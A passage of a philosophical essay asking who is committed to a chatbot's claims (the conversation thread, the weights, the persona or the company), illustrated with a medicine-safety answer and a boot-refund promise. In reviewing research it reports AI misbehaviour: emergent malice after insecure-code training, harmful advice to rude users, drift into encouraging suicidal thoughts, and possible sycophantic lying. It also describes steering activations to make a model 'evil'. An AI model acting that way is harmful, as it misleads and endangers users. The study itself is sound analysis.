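If threads can bear commitments, Monday's thread would have all four duties from the moment it called the medicines safe. It could defend the claim, withdraw it and avoid contradicting it while the claim is in its text, but it could not make amends to the user. Butlin and Viebahn would also object that losing credibility is no worse for a thread than for a thermometer, and Chalmers's argument does not show otherwise. But the thread gives Schlangen's puzzling "you" something definite to refer to, since it is one particular conversation and not a type.

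On the thread view, a commitment is confined to one conversation but has no expiry date, so it doesn't lapse when the user closes the window. A month's silence is just a longer version of the gap between any two messages. If the user reopens Monday's chat after a month, whatever answers is the next member of the same thread. If the company has changed the model in the meantime, Chalmers's thread continues but Beckmann and Butlin's virtual instance does not. A user who complains in a new chat on Thursday is addressing a different thread, although Monday's thread is still committed.

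A thread really ends when its history is gone, because no new instance can then succeed the last one. The bearer of the commitment therefore depends on the record, whereas a person does not. If you burn the letter in which your brother promised you money, he still owes it to you. But if you delete the only copy of a chat to tidy up your account, you get rid of the only party that owed you anything. A company could do the same to all its users by clearing its servers.

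Long conversations cause a different problem. Once Monday's answer has dropped out of the text the model can take in, the chatbot has no more access to it than a fresh session does. If a thread can survive some loss of its history, as Parfit's chains allow, it is still committed to an answer it cannot recall. Forgetting therefore cannot explain why Thursday's session is not committed, and the thread theorist has to say instead that it was never part of that conversation. If the commitment lapses when the text drops out, a chatbot can escape any commitment if the conversation goes on long enough.

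Pasting a transcript is harder to judge than reopening a chat. Suppose the user copies Monday's whole transcript into Thursday's session. The new instance has the same words it would have in a reopened chat, but they arrive inside the user's message. This can't be enough to make Thursday's session part of Monday's thread. Threads can pass from one model to another, so if it were enough, the user could make a rival company's chatbot answerable for the claim by pasting the transcript there. It is more sensible to say that the thread continues only if the service, not the user, supplies the earlier text, although this makes the commitment depend on who moved the text. An instance that endorses a pasted claim does become committed to it, but only because it has now made the claim itself.

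Some chat services also let users branch a conversation into two chats with the same beginning. Suppose the user does this just after Monday's answer. In one branch, the user presents a warning from a leaflet, and the chatbot withdraws its claim. In the other, the user says nothing more. Both branches contain successors of the instance that made the claim. They cannot both be identical to the original party, because they would then be identical to each other. But Parfit thought that certain links matter rather than identity, and both successors have those links. So both should inherit the commitment, like two photocopies of Hamblin's sheet of paper. Crossing out an entry on one copy does not remove it from the other, so the second branch remains committed to the claim that the first has withdrawn, and neither has contradicted itself.

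Treating the thread as the party that made the commitment works well enough for defending and withdrawing claims, but gives absurd results for debts. If a thread could owe a customer a refund, she could double the number of parties that owed her one by duplicating the thread.

### The two cases on this view

Monday's thread is committed to the claim that the medicines are safe together, and Thursday's to the claim that they are not. Neither thread has contradicted itself, so neither has broken a commitment. On this view, the user's complaint on Thursday is justified but belongs in Monday's chat, where the chatbot has to defend the answer or take it back. The sceptic denies that anyone vouched for the combination, whereas this view holds that Monday's thread did. But if the user never reopens that chat, the claim is never withdrawn, and even if the user does, a retraction cannot make up for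 three days of taking the pills.

This view works less well in the case of the boots. It implies that the first chat, in which the chatbot told the customer she had 60 days to return them, is committed to that answer, but the later chat, in which it told her she had 30, is not. If she reopens the first chat, the chatbot may well repeat that she has 60 days, but her refund has to come from the shop.

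## The view that the model's weights are committed

When the user complains on Thursday, Monday's conversation is over, but the chatbot is still running on the same weights that produced Monday's answer, unless the company has changed the model in between. So the user has reached something that was there on Monday, and perhaps the weights are what was committed.

### The case for the weights

Suppose the assistant tells ten thousand users in one week that the two medicines are safe together. The better explanation is that training left one error in the weights and all those conversations drew on it. If each conversation were a separate party, it would be a remarkable coincidence that they all made the same mistake. The user's wording, the deployer's instructions and chance all affect a particular answer, but the chatbot can answer questions about these medicines at all mainly because of its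 weights.

The weights are also the natural place to look for a model's lasting opinions, if it has any. Philosophers distinguish dispositional beliefs, which you have even when asleep, from occurrent beliefs, which are active in your mind now. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply this distinction to language models. On their account, the weights would store dispositional representations, while occurrent ones would appear in the activations, the temporary patterns of activity inside a model as it processes text.

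Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models represent the world. In one of their main examples, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. A second program, given only the model's activations, classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed too. The model had apparently learned to track the board, and what it learned was in its weights. A general assistant's weights may store facts about medicines in a similar way.

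If the chatbot takes back its mistaken claim during Monday's session, only one user benefits. The company can add a warning to the chatbot's instructions, but it has to retrain the model to remove the error itself, which changes the answer for everyone. If the point of withdrawing a false claim is to stop people from believing it, the weights most need to change.

Nobody seems to have defended this view in print. Most philosophers who discuss where a chatbot's mind might be place it in something roughly the size of a conversation, and Chalmers explicitly rejects the model as a candidate. Beckmann and Butlin come closest with their model-persona view, on which a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce its behaviour when it adopts a particular character. One such mind could be present on every server that runs the model. They add that if training eliminated every character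 except the helpful assistant, there would be just one mind per model. Murray Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists the network with its trained weights among the things a chatbot's "I" might refer to, but it also lists the network together with the saved state of one conversation, which is much more like a thread.

Chatbots do not normally talk as if they were their weights either. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five openly released models about another deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked each model whether that deployment was itself. Fewer than 1% of the replies said yes. After Hao and Ho trained the models on 1,200 short dialogues built around the idea "You ARE your weight file", 70% did. When they instead trained the models to identify with a single running process, 0% did.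 A company could therefore probably train a chatbot to accept Monday's answer as its own or to deny having given it. That training would affect whether the user gets an acknowledgement on Thursday, but not who was committed on Monday.

### Does a model keep the same opinion?

The case that the weights are committed would be stronger if they produced the same opinion on a question whatever role the chatbot was playing. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have stable dispositions to act on their internal representations. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, and they consider this perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

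Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for an opinion that stays the same when a model plays a role. They had two open models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They then used a probe, a simple classifier that learns to distinguish true statements from false ones using only a model's activations. They scaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

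The models played their characters well. After training on 300 answers in character, the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the character's false beliefs rose only 0.05 on the scale. The researchers also presented these beliefs as the model's own statements and then objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model maintained them 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also have accepted.

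More thorough training had larger effects. One method, which trains a model on a description of the character's worldview and then on self-descriptions in character, moved the false beliefs by about 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. Strangely, training on bad medical advice moved falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. So telling a model to play a part mostly leaves its internal representation of the facts unchanged, while changing its weights can alter it substantially. This is roughly what someone who thinks the weights are committed would hope to find.

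Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found less stability. They used yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to build a probe that classified answers as true or false from the internal representations of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They then gave the model scripts of two conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one it discussed whether it was conscious, and in the other it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%, and its internal representation of those facts mostly stayed the same. But its accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on questions about its consciousness, and from 78% to zero on questions about chakras. On these topics the internal representation also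 flipped, so the probe classified false answers as true. When the model played both sides of a debate about its consciousness, the representation flipped back and forth as it changed roles.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. They tested only a few conversations, but the effects were weaker in a smaller version of Gemma and the smallest version changed little, so we cannot assume that larger models are steadier. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may pick up how likely or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model treats it as true.

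It seems that a model's representation of ordinary facts survives most conversations, but a long conversation can change how the model represents the topic under discussion. A question about two medicines at the start of a session is probably like the question about sound. If a user spends an hour seeking reassurance that the pills are fine, however, the conversation may change how the model represents their safety.

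Even a steady opinion would not show who is committed. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's inconsistent answers might come from a stable goal of pleasing the user, in which case some of those answers are lies. Perhaps the model represented the combination as dangerous all along, but said "safe" on Monday because the user seemed to want to hear it. People are as committed to their lies as to their sincere claims, so knowing what a model represents as true would not tell us what it is committed to.

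### Can a file of numbers owe anything?

Weights on a disk do nothing until a computer runs them, but this alone is a weak reason to attribute Monday's claim only to the running instance. A sleeping pharmacist is still committed to what she told a customer that afternoon, and a company can be committed even though it acts only through people and machines.

An argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, is a more serious problem for this view. Helton holds that you believe something only if you ought to give it up when you meet strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do something only if you can. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models can respond to evidence within a conversation, but they concede that this reply may work only for occurrent beliefs. If Helton is right, the representations stored in the fixed weights are "not subject to rational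 obligations".

An assertoric commitment consists of obligations, so this is a serious problem for the view that the weights are committed. The company can retrain the weights, but a publisher can also correct a dosage table in the next edition of a textbook. Every copy of the old edition contains the same error, which explains why many doctors made the same mistake, and the new edition corrects it for everyone. The arguments from common cause and correction in bulk therefore apply to the textbook too, yet the authors and publisher, not the textbook, have to answer for the table. Unlike a textbook, a running model can respond to objections, but it does so within a conversation, and its weights are the same afterwards whatever the outcome.

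### Too many commitments

The same weights will also produce almost any assertion under suitable instructions. When Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and supplied two sample answers, its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%. Someone who thinks the weights are committed can reply that this was a game, and that an actor isn't committed to her lines. But the instruction that makes it a game is part of the conversation, so we can't tell from the weights alone which claims count as commitments.

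Leaving out the games would not be enough, because models also give opposite answers to people who ask in earnest. If the weights were committed to all of those answers, Hamblin's sheet of paper for a popular model would soon contain many claims alongside their denials, and nobody could use it to hold the model to anything.

One set of weights can also serve more than one product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Suppose Mythos makes a claim about a toxin to a laboratory, and a member of the public asks Fable to justify it. On the weights view, this person is asking the party that made the claim, but Fable may refuse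 to discuss it. People can be in the same position. A doctor who works at a military hospital and a public clinic has one set of opinions, some of which she can discuss only at the hospital. And because one company offers both products, it can correct a mistake in both.

Openly released weights are a much harder case, since anyone can download them and unconnected companies can run the same model. Suppose the boot shop's chatbot runs on the same model as the chatbot of a furniture shop in another country. If the weights are committed to the 60-day refund period, then the furniture shop's chatbot is as committed to it as the one that told the customer about it, and she could take her complaint to either. That is surely wrong, since the furniture shop has never sold her anything and its chatbot has no access to the boot shop's terms.

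Releasing the weights also undermines the argument about correction. A developer can retrain its own copy but cannot directly change the copies on other people's machines. Those people can retrain theirs, as Hao and Ho did when they made 25 variants of their five models. They trained some of these to treat any change to the weights as producing a different individual. By that standard, a deployer could escape its chatbot's commitments by training it a little more.

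### Only what the model says reliably

A more cautious defender could say that the weights are committed only to claims they produce reliably across contexts. This excludes the opposite-day answers. It also excludes the refund period, because a different shop's instructions would produce a different answer. The weights would still be committed to claims such as that taking aspirin with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, which a good model should make on any service that lets it discuss medicines.

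To identify these claims, a tester would ask the same question in many fresh sessions while varying the wording, the language and the deployer's instructions. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) shows how much work this can involve. Its benchmark tests 16 models on 4,411 items of factual knowledge and mathematical reasoning, with 76,766 queries, or about 17 per item. It also measures whether the models' internal representations stay stable, because consistent answers alone do not show that stable knowledge lies behind them.

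The tester could then borrow two behavioural tests from Sturgeon and colleagues. One is to object to the claim and see whether the model stands by it. The other is to ask a question whose answer depends on the claim, such as whether a patient who already takes one of the medicines should avoid the other. A claim should pass both, because the results can differ. When playing a character, Llama reasoned from its false beliefs about a third of the time but defended them much less often. A probe would provide a further, rough check. The model defended about 7% of statements whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

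A model's judgments are probably least stable on obscure facts. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how a model's judgments of truth shift when researchers change which statements they label as true, and links the stability of those judgments to familiarity. If that holds for medicines, a model's judgment about a rare combination is more likely to shift than its judgment about aspirin and warfarin.

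These tests would be worth running, because a company could use them to find errors to train out of the model. But they measure reliability, and a speaker can be committed to something she says only once. If a pharmacist tells one customer that two medicines are safe together, she cannot excuse herself by showing that she tells everyone else the opposite. Under the cautious version, though, the more unusual a chatbot's mistake is, the less the weights are committed to it. The user also could not have known on Monday whether the answer was reliable without first running the tests.

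### The medicines and the boots

If the weights are committed to everything they produce, the user who complains on Thursday is addressing the right party, even in a new session. But the complaint achieves little, because the weights have no record of Monday's answer and cannot make amends for it. The weights are also by now committed to both answers about the medicines.

On the cautious version, the result depends on which answer the model usually gives. If its answers are evenly divided, the weights were never committed to either one, and the user is no better off than under the sceptic's view. If it nearly always answers that the combination is unsafe, the weights were already committed to Thursday's answer on Monday. The user then took the pills for three days because of a slip for which the weights are not accountable.

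Both versions fit the boots example less well. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) suggests that weights may hold general knowledge and tendencies, while external memory can hold an individual agent's experiences and decisions. A shop's refund period is not general knowledge, so the chatbot either took the 60 days from material the shop supplied or made the figure up. The strict version still commits the weights to that figure on every service that runs them, while the cautious version does not commit them at all.

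## The view that the assistant's persona is committed

On the persona view, the assistant's recurring character made the claim about the medicines on Monday and is still committed to it on Thursday. Most users who complained on Thursday would say they were complaining to the assistant, which has the same name, manner and eagerness to help as on Monday, and not to a file of numbers. The persona view has a clear advantage over the view that the weights are committed, because it can attribute claims made in role-play to the character being played. The same weights can also produce Charles Darwin or a pirate, and hardly anyone wants to hold the assistant to what it says as a pirate.

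### How training produces a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, traces the character to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict how documents continue. One of the essay's examples is a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. After training on enough books, articles and forum arguments, it can simulate a great many characters, rather as a novelist can.

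In the second stage, the company trains the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful and accurate replies. Marks and colleagues think this mostly selects and refines one of the model's existing characters. They distinguish the Assistant from the model that writes its lines, and they are willing to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals as one might discuss David's.

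Some of the evidence for this view comes from training that has surprisingly wide effects. Researchers trained a model to slip insecure code into its answers, and it also expressed a desire to harm people. The two behaviors have little in common, except that someone who would sneak security holes into your code is more likely to be malicious in general. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the same training did not have this effect, presumably because a helpful person might also write it on request. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of this.

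Chatbots also describe themselves in oddly human ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Finally, there is evidence from inside the models. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controls the malicious behaviour is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters.

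Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. One rival view is that the model has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask, and another is that it is a neutral simulator with no goals. They also report a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss. Heads meant the assistant would get a task it liked, and tails one it disliked. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, so the Assistant's preferences seem to affect even text not in its voice.

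In *Story Imprinting* (2026), experimenters trained GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Because the stories contained no AI characters, the experimenters think this result may conflict with the persona selection model. They also found that the Assistant picks up more habits from characters who resemble it.

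Marks and colleagues point out that if a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. Monday's mistake about the medicines is probably of the second kind, since the error is in the weights, which correspond to the author in this analogy. But the character is still the one who said it. Someone who holds the persona view can therefore accept that the weights caused the mistake without concluding that the weights were committed to it.

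### Finding a trait inside a model

For a persona to stay committed from Monday to Thursday, there should be a way to tell that it is the same persona on both days. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, can at least measure whether a model has the same traits.

At each layer of a model, its activations form a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A persona vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery or malice. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapt a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To find the direction for "evil", they write some prompts that bring out the trait and others that suppress it. The model then responds to the same situations under both, such as finding a neighbour's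 lost wallet full of cash. A second model scores the responses, and the researchers keep only those that make sense and show the intended character. They average the model's activations over each group and subtract:

v = h⁺ − h⁻

Here h⁺ is the average for the evil responses, h⁻ is the average for the harmless ones, and v is the persona vector. To monitor a new conversation, researchers measure how far the model's activations lie in the direction of v. A high value suggests that the model is about to show the trait. To change its behaviour, they add some of the vector to its activations, h, as it writes:

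h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction, and μ is the typical size of the activations at that layer, so c sets the strength of the push as a fraction of that size. A positive c makes the model more evil, while a negative c suppresses the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests using a negative c to undo unwanted effects of training.

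Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the method to copies of an open model, OLMo-3 7B, saved at different points in its training. They could extract working vectors after 0.22% of the first stage, although humour had barely emerged by the end of that stage. Vectors from these early copies could steer the finished chatbot. This supports the idea that the second stage draws on characters the model can already play.

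Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant persona in the activations of three open models. They had the models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and compared the average activations for each role. The roles differed most along a range from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as evaluators and consultants. The models' default Assistant was within 3% of the sober end of that range.

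Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to the Assistant, but emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature drew them away. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues reduced such behaviour by keeping the activations within their normal range, and they conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

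These measurements also depend on the model's persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas. A vector that works on a general assistant may therefore work less well on a shop's chatbot with its own personality.

### When the assistant plays a part

Suppose the boot shop tells its chatbot, "You are Rosie, a cheerful expert on footwear." Rosie might be the Assistant under another name, or somebody new. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar question in Google's small model Gemma 3 4B. It uses 42,500 samples of the model's writing. In 7,500 the model answered as the default Assistant, in 30,000 it played one of four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), and in 5,000 it wrote a story.

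They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler features, many of which match a recognizable idea. They discarded features that were rare or didn't distinguish the settings, which left 108 to 225 at each of the three layers they examined. To find out what each feature did, they strengthened and weakened it and compared the resulting texts with normal ones.

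A few of the features produced typical Assistant behaviour, such as offering help or comforting the user. On average, these features were active in 81.8% of the Assistant samples and 56.6% of the roleplay samples, but in no more than 2.2% of the story samples. The feature for validating the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every role, including the dog. Danilov and colleagues conclude that the roles keep a core of the Assistant and add to it, while characters in stories lack that core. They confirmed their main findings on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

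On this evidence, Rosie is probably the Assistant with some additions. This fits how we would naturally assign the claims. If a user requests a story in which a pharmacist calls two medicines safe together, the assistant has not told the user that they are, whereas if Rosie tells a customer that she has 60 days to return her boots, someone has made that claim to her. But we can see this difference without looking inside the model, since Rosie is answering a customer's question about real boots and the fictional pharmacist is not. The customer would have just as much reason to rely on the answer even if Rosie and the Assistant had no features in common.

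The study covered only four roles, and its samples were short replies to emotional messages in English. Danilov and colleagues also warn that sharing a core "does not establish a shared subject of experience", and that a role's own features do not establish a new subject, so the janitor and the dog may be one speaker or two.

### Two ways to count personas

Beckmann and Butlin propose two views in which personas mark the boundaries of minds. Both views rely on the idea that models tend to settle into a few stable regions of the space that Lu and colleagues mapped. Beckmann and Butlin see some evidence for three such regions: the helpful assistant, the "evil" character that appears after training on insecure code, and "Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious being that people write to him about.

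On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation during which one persona is active. If Monday's chat had drifted from the assistant to Aura, it would have contained two minds, one after the other. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain. His friends said that he was "no longer Gage", but we usually think he was the same person after the accident. Gage kept his memories, and Aura would likewise have access to everything the assistant had said. The comparison counts heavily against the view as an account of commitment. If Gage had owed a friend money before the accident, becoming more impulsive would not have excused him from repaying it.

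The model-persona view, described earlier as the nearest thing to a defence of the weights, is more promising for Thursday's user. It treats every appearance of a persona in the same model as the same mind. Suppose a user grows attached to Aura, loses the account, and coaxes the same model into the same character again. It seems natural to say the user has to some extent got Aura back. Beckmann and Butlin also use an example from the television series *Pantheon*, in which an engineer named Chanda exists only as an uploaded mind. His captors run several copies at once and wipe their memories every day. Each copy has Chanda's skills, temperament and values, and viewers can think of them all as Chanda.

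The main objection is that nothing passes from one session to the next, although the model's internal states do carry over within a chat. Beckmann and Butlin led the model Qwen 3 32B into the Aura character, then edited the stored activations from its earlier turns, moving them towards the assistant. Asked "who are you?" ten times before the edit, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, but after the edit it always called itself a "language model". So the persona lasts through a conversation partly because the model draws on its own earlier states, which a new session doesn't have.

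Two sessions with the same persona can also hold opposite beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a human believing different things at different times. That reply may work for belief, but it is harder to apply to commitment. Suppose one copy of Chanda tells a colleague that some code is ready, and the colleague complains to another copy. The second Chanda might admit that it sounds like him, but he could reasonably add that he didn't say it.

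Keeling and Street's defense of the reality of characters helps Thursday's user even less. They use Dennett's idea of a "real pattern", one that lets us describe or predict something more efficiently than by listing all its parts. In the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules, a shape called a glider appears to crawl across the grid. The glider consists only of cells, but someone who knows about gliders can predict the grid without working out every cell. Keeling and Street think a chatbot's character is this kind of pattern in the exchange between user and model.

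They contrast this with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. We can predict much of the game from what the Queen wants, but we can predict it at least as well from what Roberta wants, and this also works when the players stop to argue about the rules. So the only minds at the table are Roberta's and Callum's. They argue that a chatbot has no counterpart to Roberta, because the model doesn't behave like a mind apart from the characters it produces.

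If so, there is no player behind the assistant whom the user could blame instead. But Keeling and Street also hold that a character in the weights is "merely potential" until a conversation brings it into existence. Monday's assistant and Thursday's would then be two patterns of the same type, like two gliders on separate grids. Their view therefore has nearly the same implication as the view that the commitment ends with the conversation.

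### Recognizing the assistant

Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, asks what people recognize when they think an unfamiliar text sounds just like Claude. He compares it to hearing a new guitar solo and thinking it sounds like David Gilmour. The listener may be right about the style even if the guitarist is an imitator. Loi suggests that Claude may have a real character in this sense, a set of tendencies that shows up in new situations and not just in favourite phrases. He proposes blind tests to check this but does not claim to know the result.

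Even if the tests succeeded, they would not show that the same individual produced two pieces of text. A human parodist or another company's model could reproduce Claude's character, and a single conversation could continue after that character disappeared. Loi therefore separates the continuity of a character from the continuity of whatever has that character. *The Artificial Self* likewise finds many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model or the persona.

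The persona view has a serious problem. If a recognizable character were enough to make a speaker answerable for the assistant's claims, a skilled parodist would be answerable for them, and the assistant could avoid responsibility for them by becoming curt. A user who recognizes the assistant on Thursday has good evidence about how it will behave, but not good evidence that it made Monday's claim.

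Loi does think that character may be what some users care about most. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, many people objected to losing a character they found warm and familiar, and the company restored access to the model. But the user in the medicines case wants somebody to answer for a statement, and a familiar manner does not provide that.

### Standing commitments and particular claims

The persona view looks much better if we distinguish a speaker's standing commitments from their particular claims. A standing commitment, such as a policy of being honest or of admitting uncertainty, applies whenever the speaker talks. A particular claim, such as Monday's answer, is something the speaker said to someone on one occasion. Each new Dread Pirate Roberts can keep his predecessors' policy of taking no prisoners. But if an earlier Roberts told a merchant that a certain harbour was safe, the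 new one didn't say it and may know nothing about it.

A persona can carry a standing commitment from one session to the next without a record. If training has made the assistant honest, for example, it starts every conversation honest. A claim the assistant made on Monday does not carry over in this way, because making it did not change the persona. Making a claim may not change a pharmacist's character either, but her commitments come from her history, which the persona does not have.

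The assistant presents its answers as true, and if a user asks whether it will admit its mistakes, it will normally say yes. This matters because one might object that an honest character is only a tendency, just as a thermometer can be accurate without being committed to accuracy. If chatbots can commit themselves to anything, each session can commit itself to the policy anew by saying such things. A standing commitment is then more like an oath that every new member of a profession takes than a debt that passes from Monday to Thursday.

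This gives the user a fair complaint on Thursday, because the assistant is supposed to say when it is unsure and on Monday it didn't. The complaint is about a policy that also applies to Thursday's session, and Monday's answer is the evidence that the assistant broke it. If the user pastes that answer into the chat, an honest assistant should also correct it, as it would correct a stranger's dangerous mistake.

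Users may not be able to rely fully on such a policy. The model in *Story Imprinting* gave safe advice to polite users and sometimes harmful advice to rude ones, so most people would never have discovered the exception. If defenders of the persona say that the real assistant is honest and that something else took over in the bad conversations, its honesty becomes impossible to disprove. People who say "I wasn't myself" after losing their temper are usually apologizing, so they still accept responsibility for what they did.

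### Who signs the constitution?

Companies now publish descriptions of the character they want their chatbots to have. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* suggests the first may have been Anthropic's "helpful, honest, and harmless", from 2021. Anthropic later wrote a constitution for Claude. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026 around five values, one of them honesty and transparency.

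These documents state what a company wants from its models. If the assistant misleads someone, the company has failed in its aim or perhaps broken its word, depending on what the company promised. Marks and colleagues think that Claude's constitution also "actually plays a role in constituting Claude". The Pangolin experiment makes that plausible because it shows that training a model on a description of a character can be enough to produce the behaviour described.

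Giving a character a trait does not commit it to anything. If Conan Doyle had written in his notes that Dr Watson always tells the truth, the notes would have helped to make Watson truthful, but Watson would still have promised nothing. A chatbot is better compared to an employee who is bound by a code of conduct she did not write, because she accepted it when she took the job. A chatbot can endorse its company's policy in conversation, and a user can then hold that session to the endorsement. Unlike the employee, though, it could not have turned down the job, and the company trained it to agree.

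The documents therefore seem to commit only the companies. OpenAI could reorganize its Model Spec without asking any persona to agree to the new version, which would be strange if the persona were a party to it. A general policy of honesty also does not include the claim that these two medicines are safe together. We can use the policy to judge how the assistant should have answered on Monday, but it cannot commit anyone to the answer the assistant gave.

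### What the user and the customer can complain about

On the strong version of the persona view, the assistant is committed to everything it says in character. The user who complains on Thursday is then no better off than if the weights were committed. On the weaker version, which is easier to defend, the assistant was committed to honesty and care on both days, but Thursday's assistant was not committed to Monday's claim. The user can object that the assistant should not have sounded so sure on Monday, and can expect a correction after showing it the old answer. The persona cannot make amends on either version.

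In the case of the boots, the 60-day refund period is not part of Rosie's character. If Rosie made up the 60 days, the customer can complain that the chatbot broke a policy of honesty. But she mainly wants to return her boots, and the shop decides whether she can. Her case for a refund would be just as strong if the shop replaced Rosie next month with a chatbot that had a different persona.

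## The view that the company is committed

If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a pair of boots, she can show the message to an employee and expect the shop to deal with it. On the company view she is right to expect this, because the shop told her so through its chatbot, much as it might have through a sign by the till.

But somebody at the shop chose the words on the sign, whereas a chatbot composes its own. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, explains how one party can speak for another and still choose the words. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa out to buy whole wheat flour. He doesn't know the brands or the price, so she has to work out what to say in the store. But if anyone asks why she bought whole wheat flour, Bart is the one who should answer.

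Nickel thinks machines can be proxies of this kind. Google Maps can give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human has ever considered. The machine composes the words, but the company that deploys it can give them the force of a claim or a promise. Nickel finds it absurd to hold a computer to its promises, so responsibility must lie with people or companies, "or with nobody at all". He expects law and custom to settle part of the question. He also foresaw that a company might try to escape responsibility, as when an airline's automated ticket seller overlooks a recent price rise and the airline says the sales don't bind it because they were not what it intended.

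### Speaking for an organisation

When an official announces that the city council approves the money for a new bus station, the approval is the council's, and she may have voted against it herself. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, draw on the philosopher Kirk Ludwig's work on such spokespeople. In one of their examples, a tax official in Missouri writes to tell a taxpayer that she still owes $198. The tax code already commits the state to demanding the money, and the official makes the demand on its behalf. If he has invented the figures, he has lied on behalf of Missouri. Green and Michel think a machine could do similar work. They imagine a police robot that stops speeding drivers, asks them to explain, and decides whether to fine them 20 euros or let them off with a warning.

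Their argument applies to proxies that keep within the commitments of their principal, whoever they speak for. That covers a chatbot that reports the shop's policy correctly. But suppose the chatbot said "60 days" when the policy was 30 days all along. That statement falls outside the shop's commitments, so the argument doesn't show that the shop said it, even though this is when the customer most needs somebody to be committed.

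What human staff can commit a company to depends on their job rather than on its internal rules. A sales assistant who wrongly tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a purchase generally commits the shop, because customers expect sales assistants to know about returns and cannot see the shop's rules. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's account of group assertion allows for this. She holds that a group can assert something through a spokesperson who has the authority to speak for it on that subject. That authority covers mistaken statements as well as correct ones. Lackey also requires the spokesperson to intend to convey the information, which may rule out chatbots. Green and Michel require only that the speaker have objectives, which they think a machine could have without being conscious.

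Suppose that an airline's press officer announces on Monday that the airline will pay all refunds within a week, and then resigns. On Thursday a reporter asks her successor about the announcement. He has never heard of it and can reasonably ask for time to check, but he can't deny that the airline said it on the grounds that he didn't. He is not to blame for the statement or personally committed to it, but while he speaks for the airline he has to treat it as the airline's own and either stand by it or withdraw it. A new session of the shop's chatbot is in the same position, except that the press officer can look in the files, while the chatbot can do so only if the shop gives it access.

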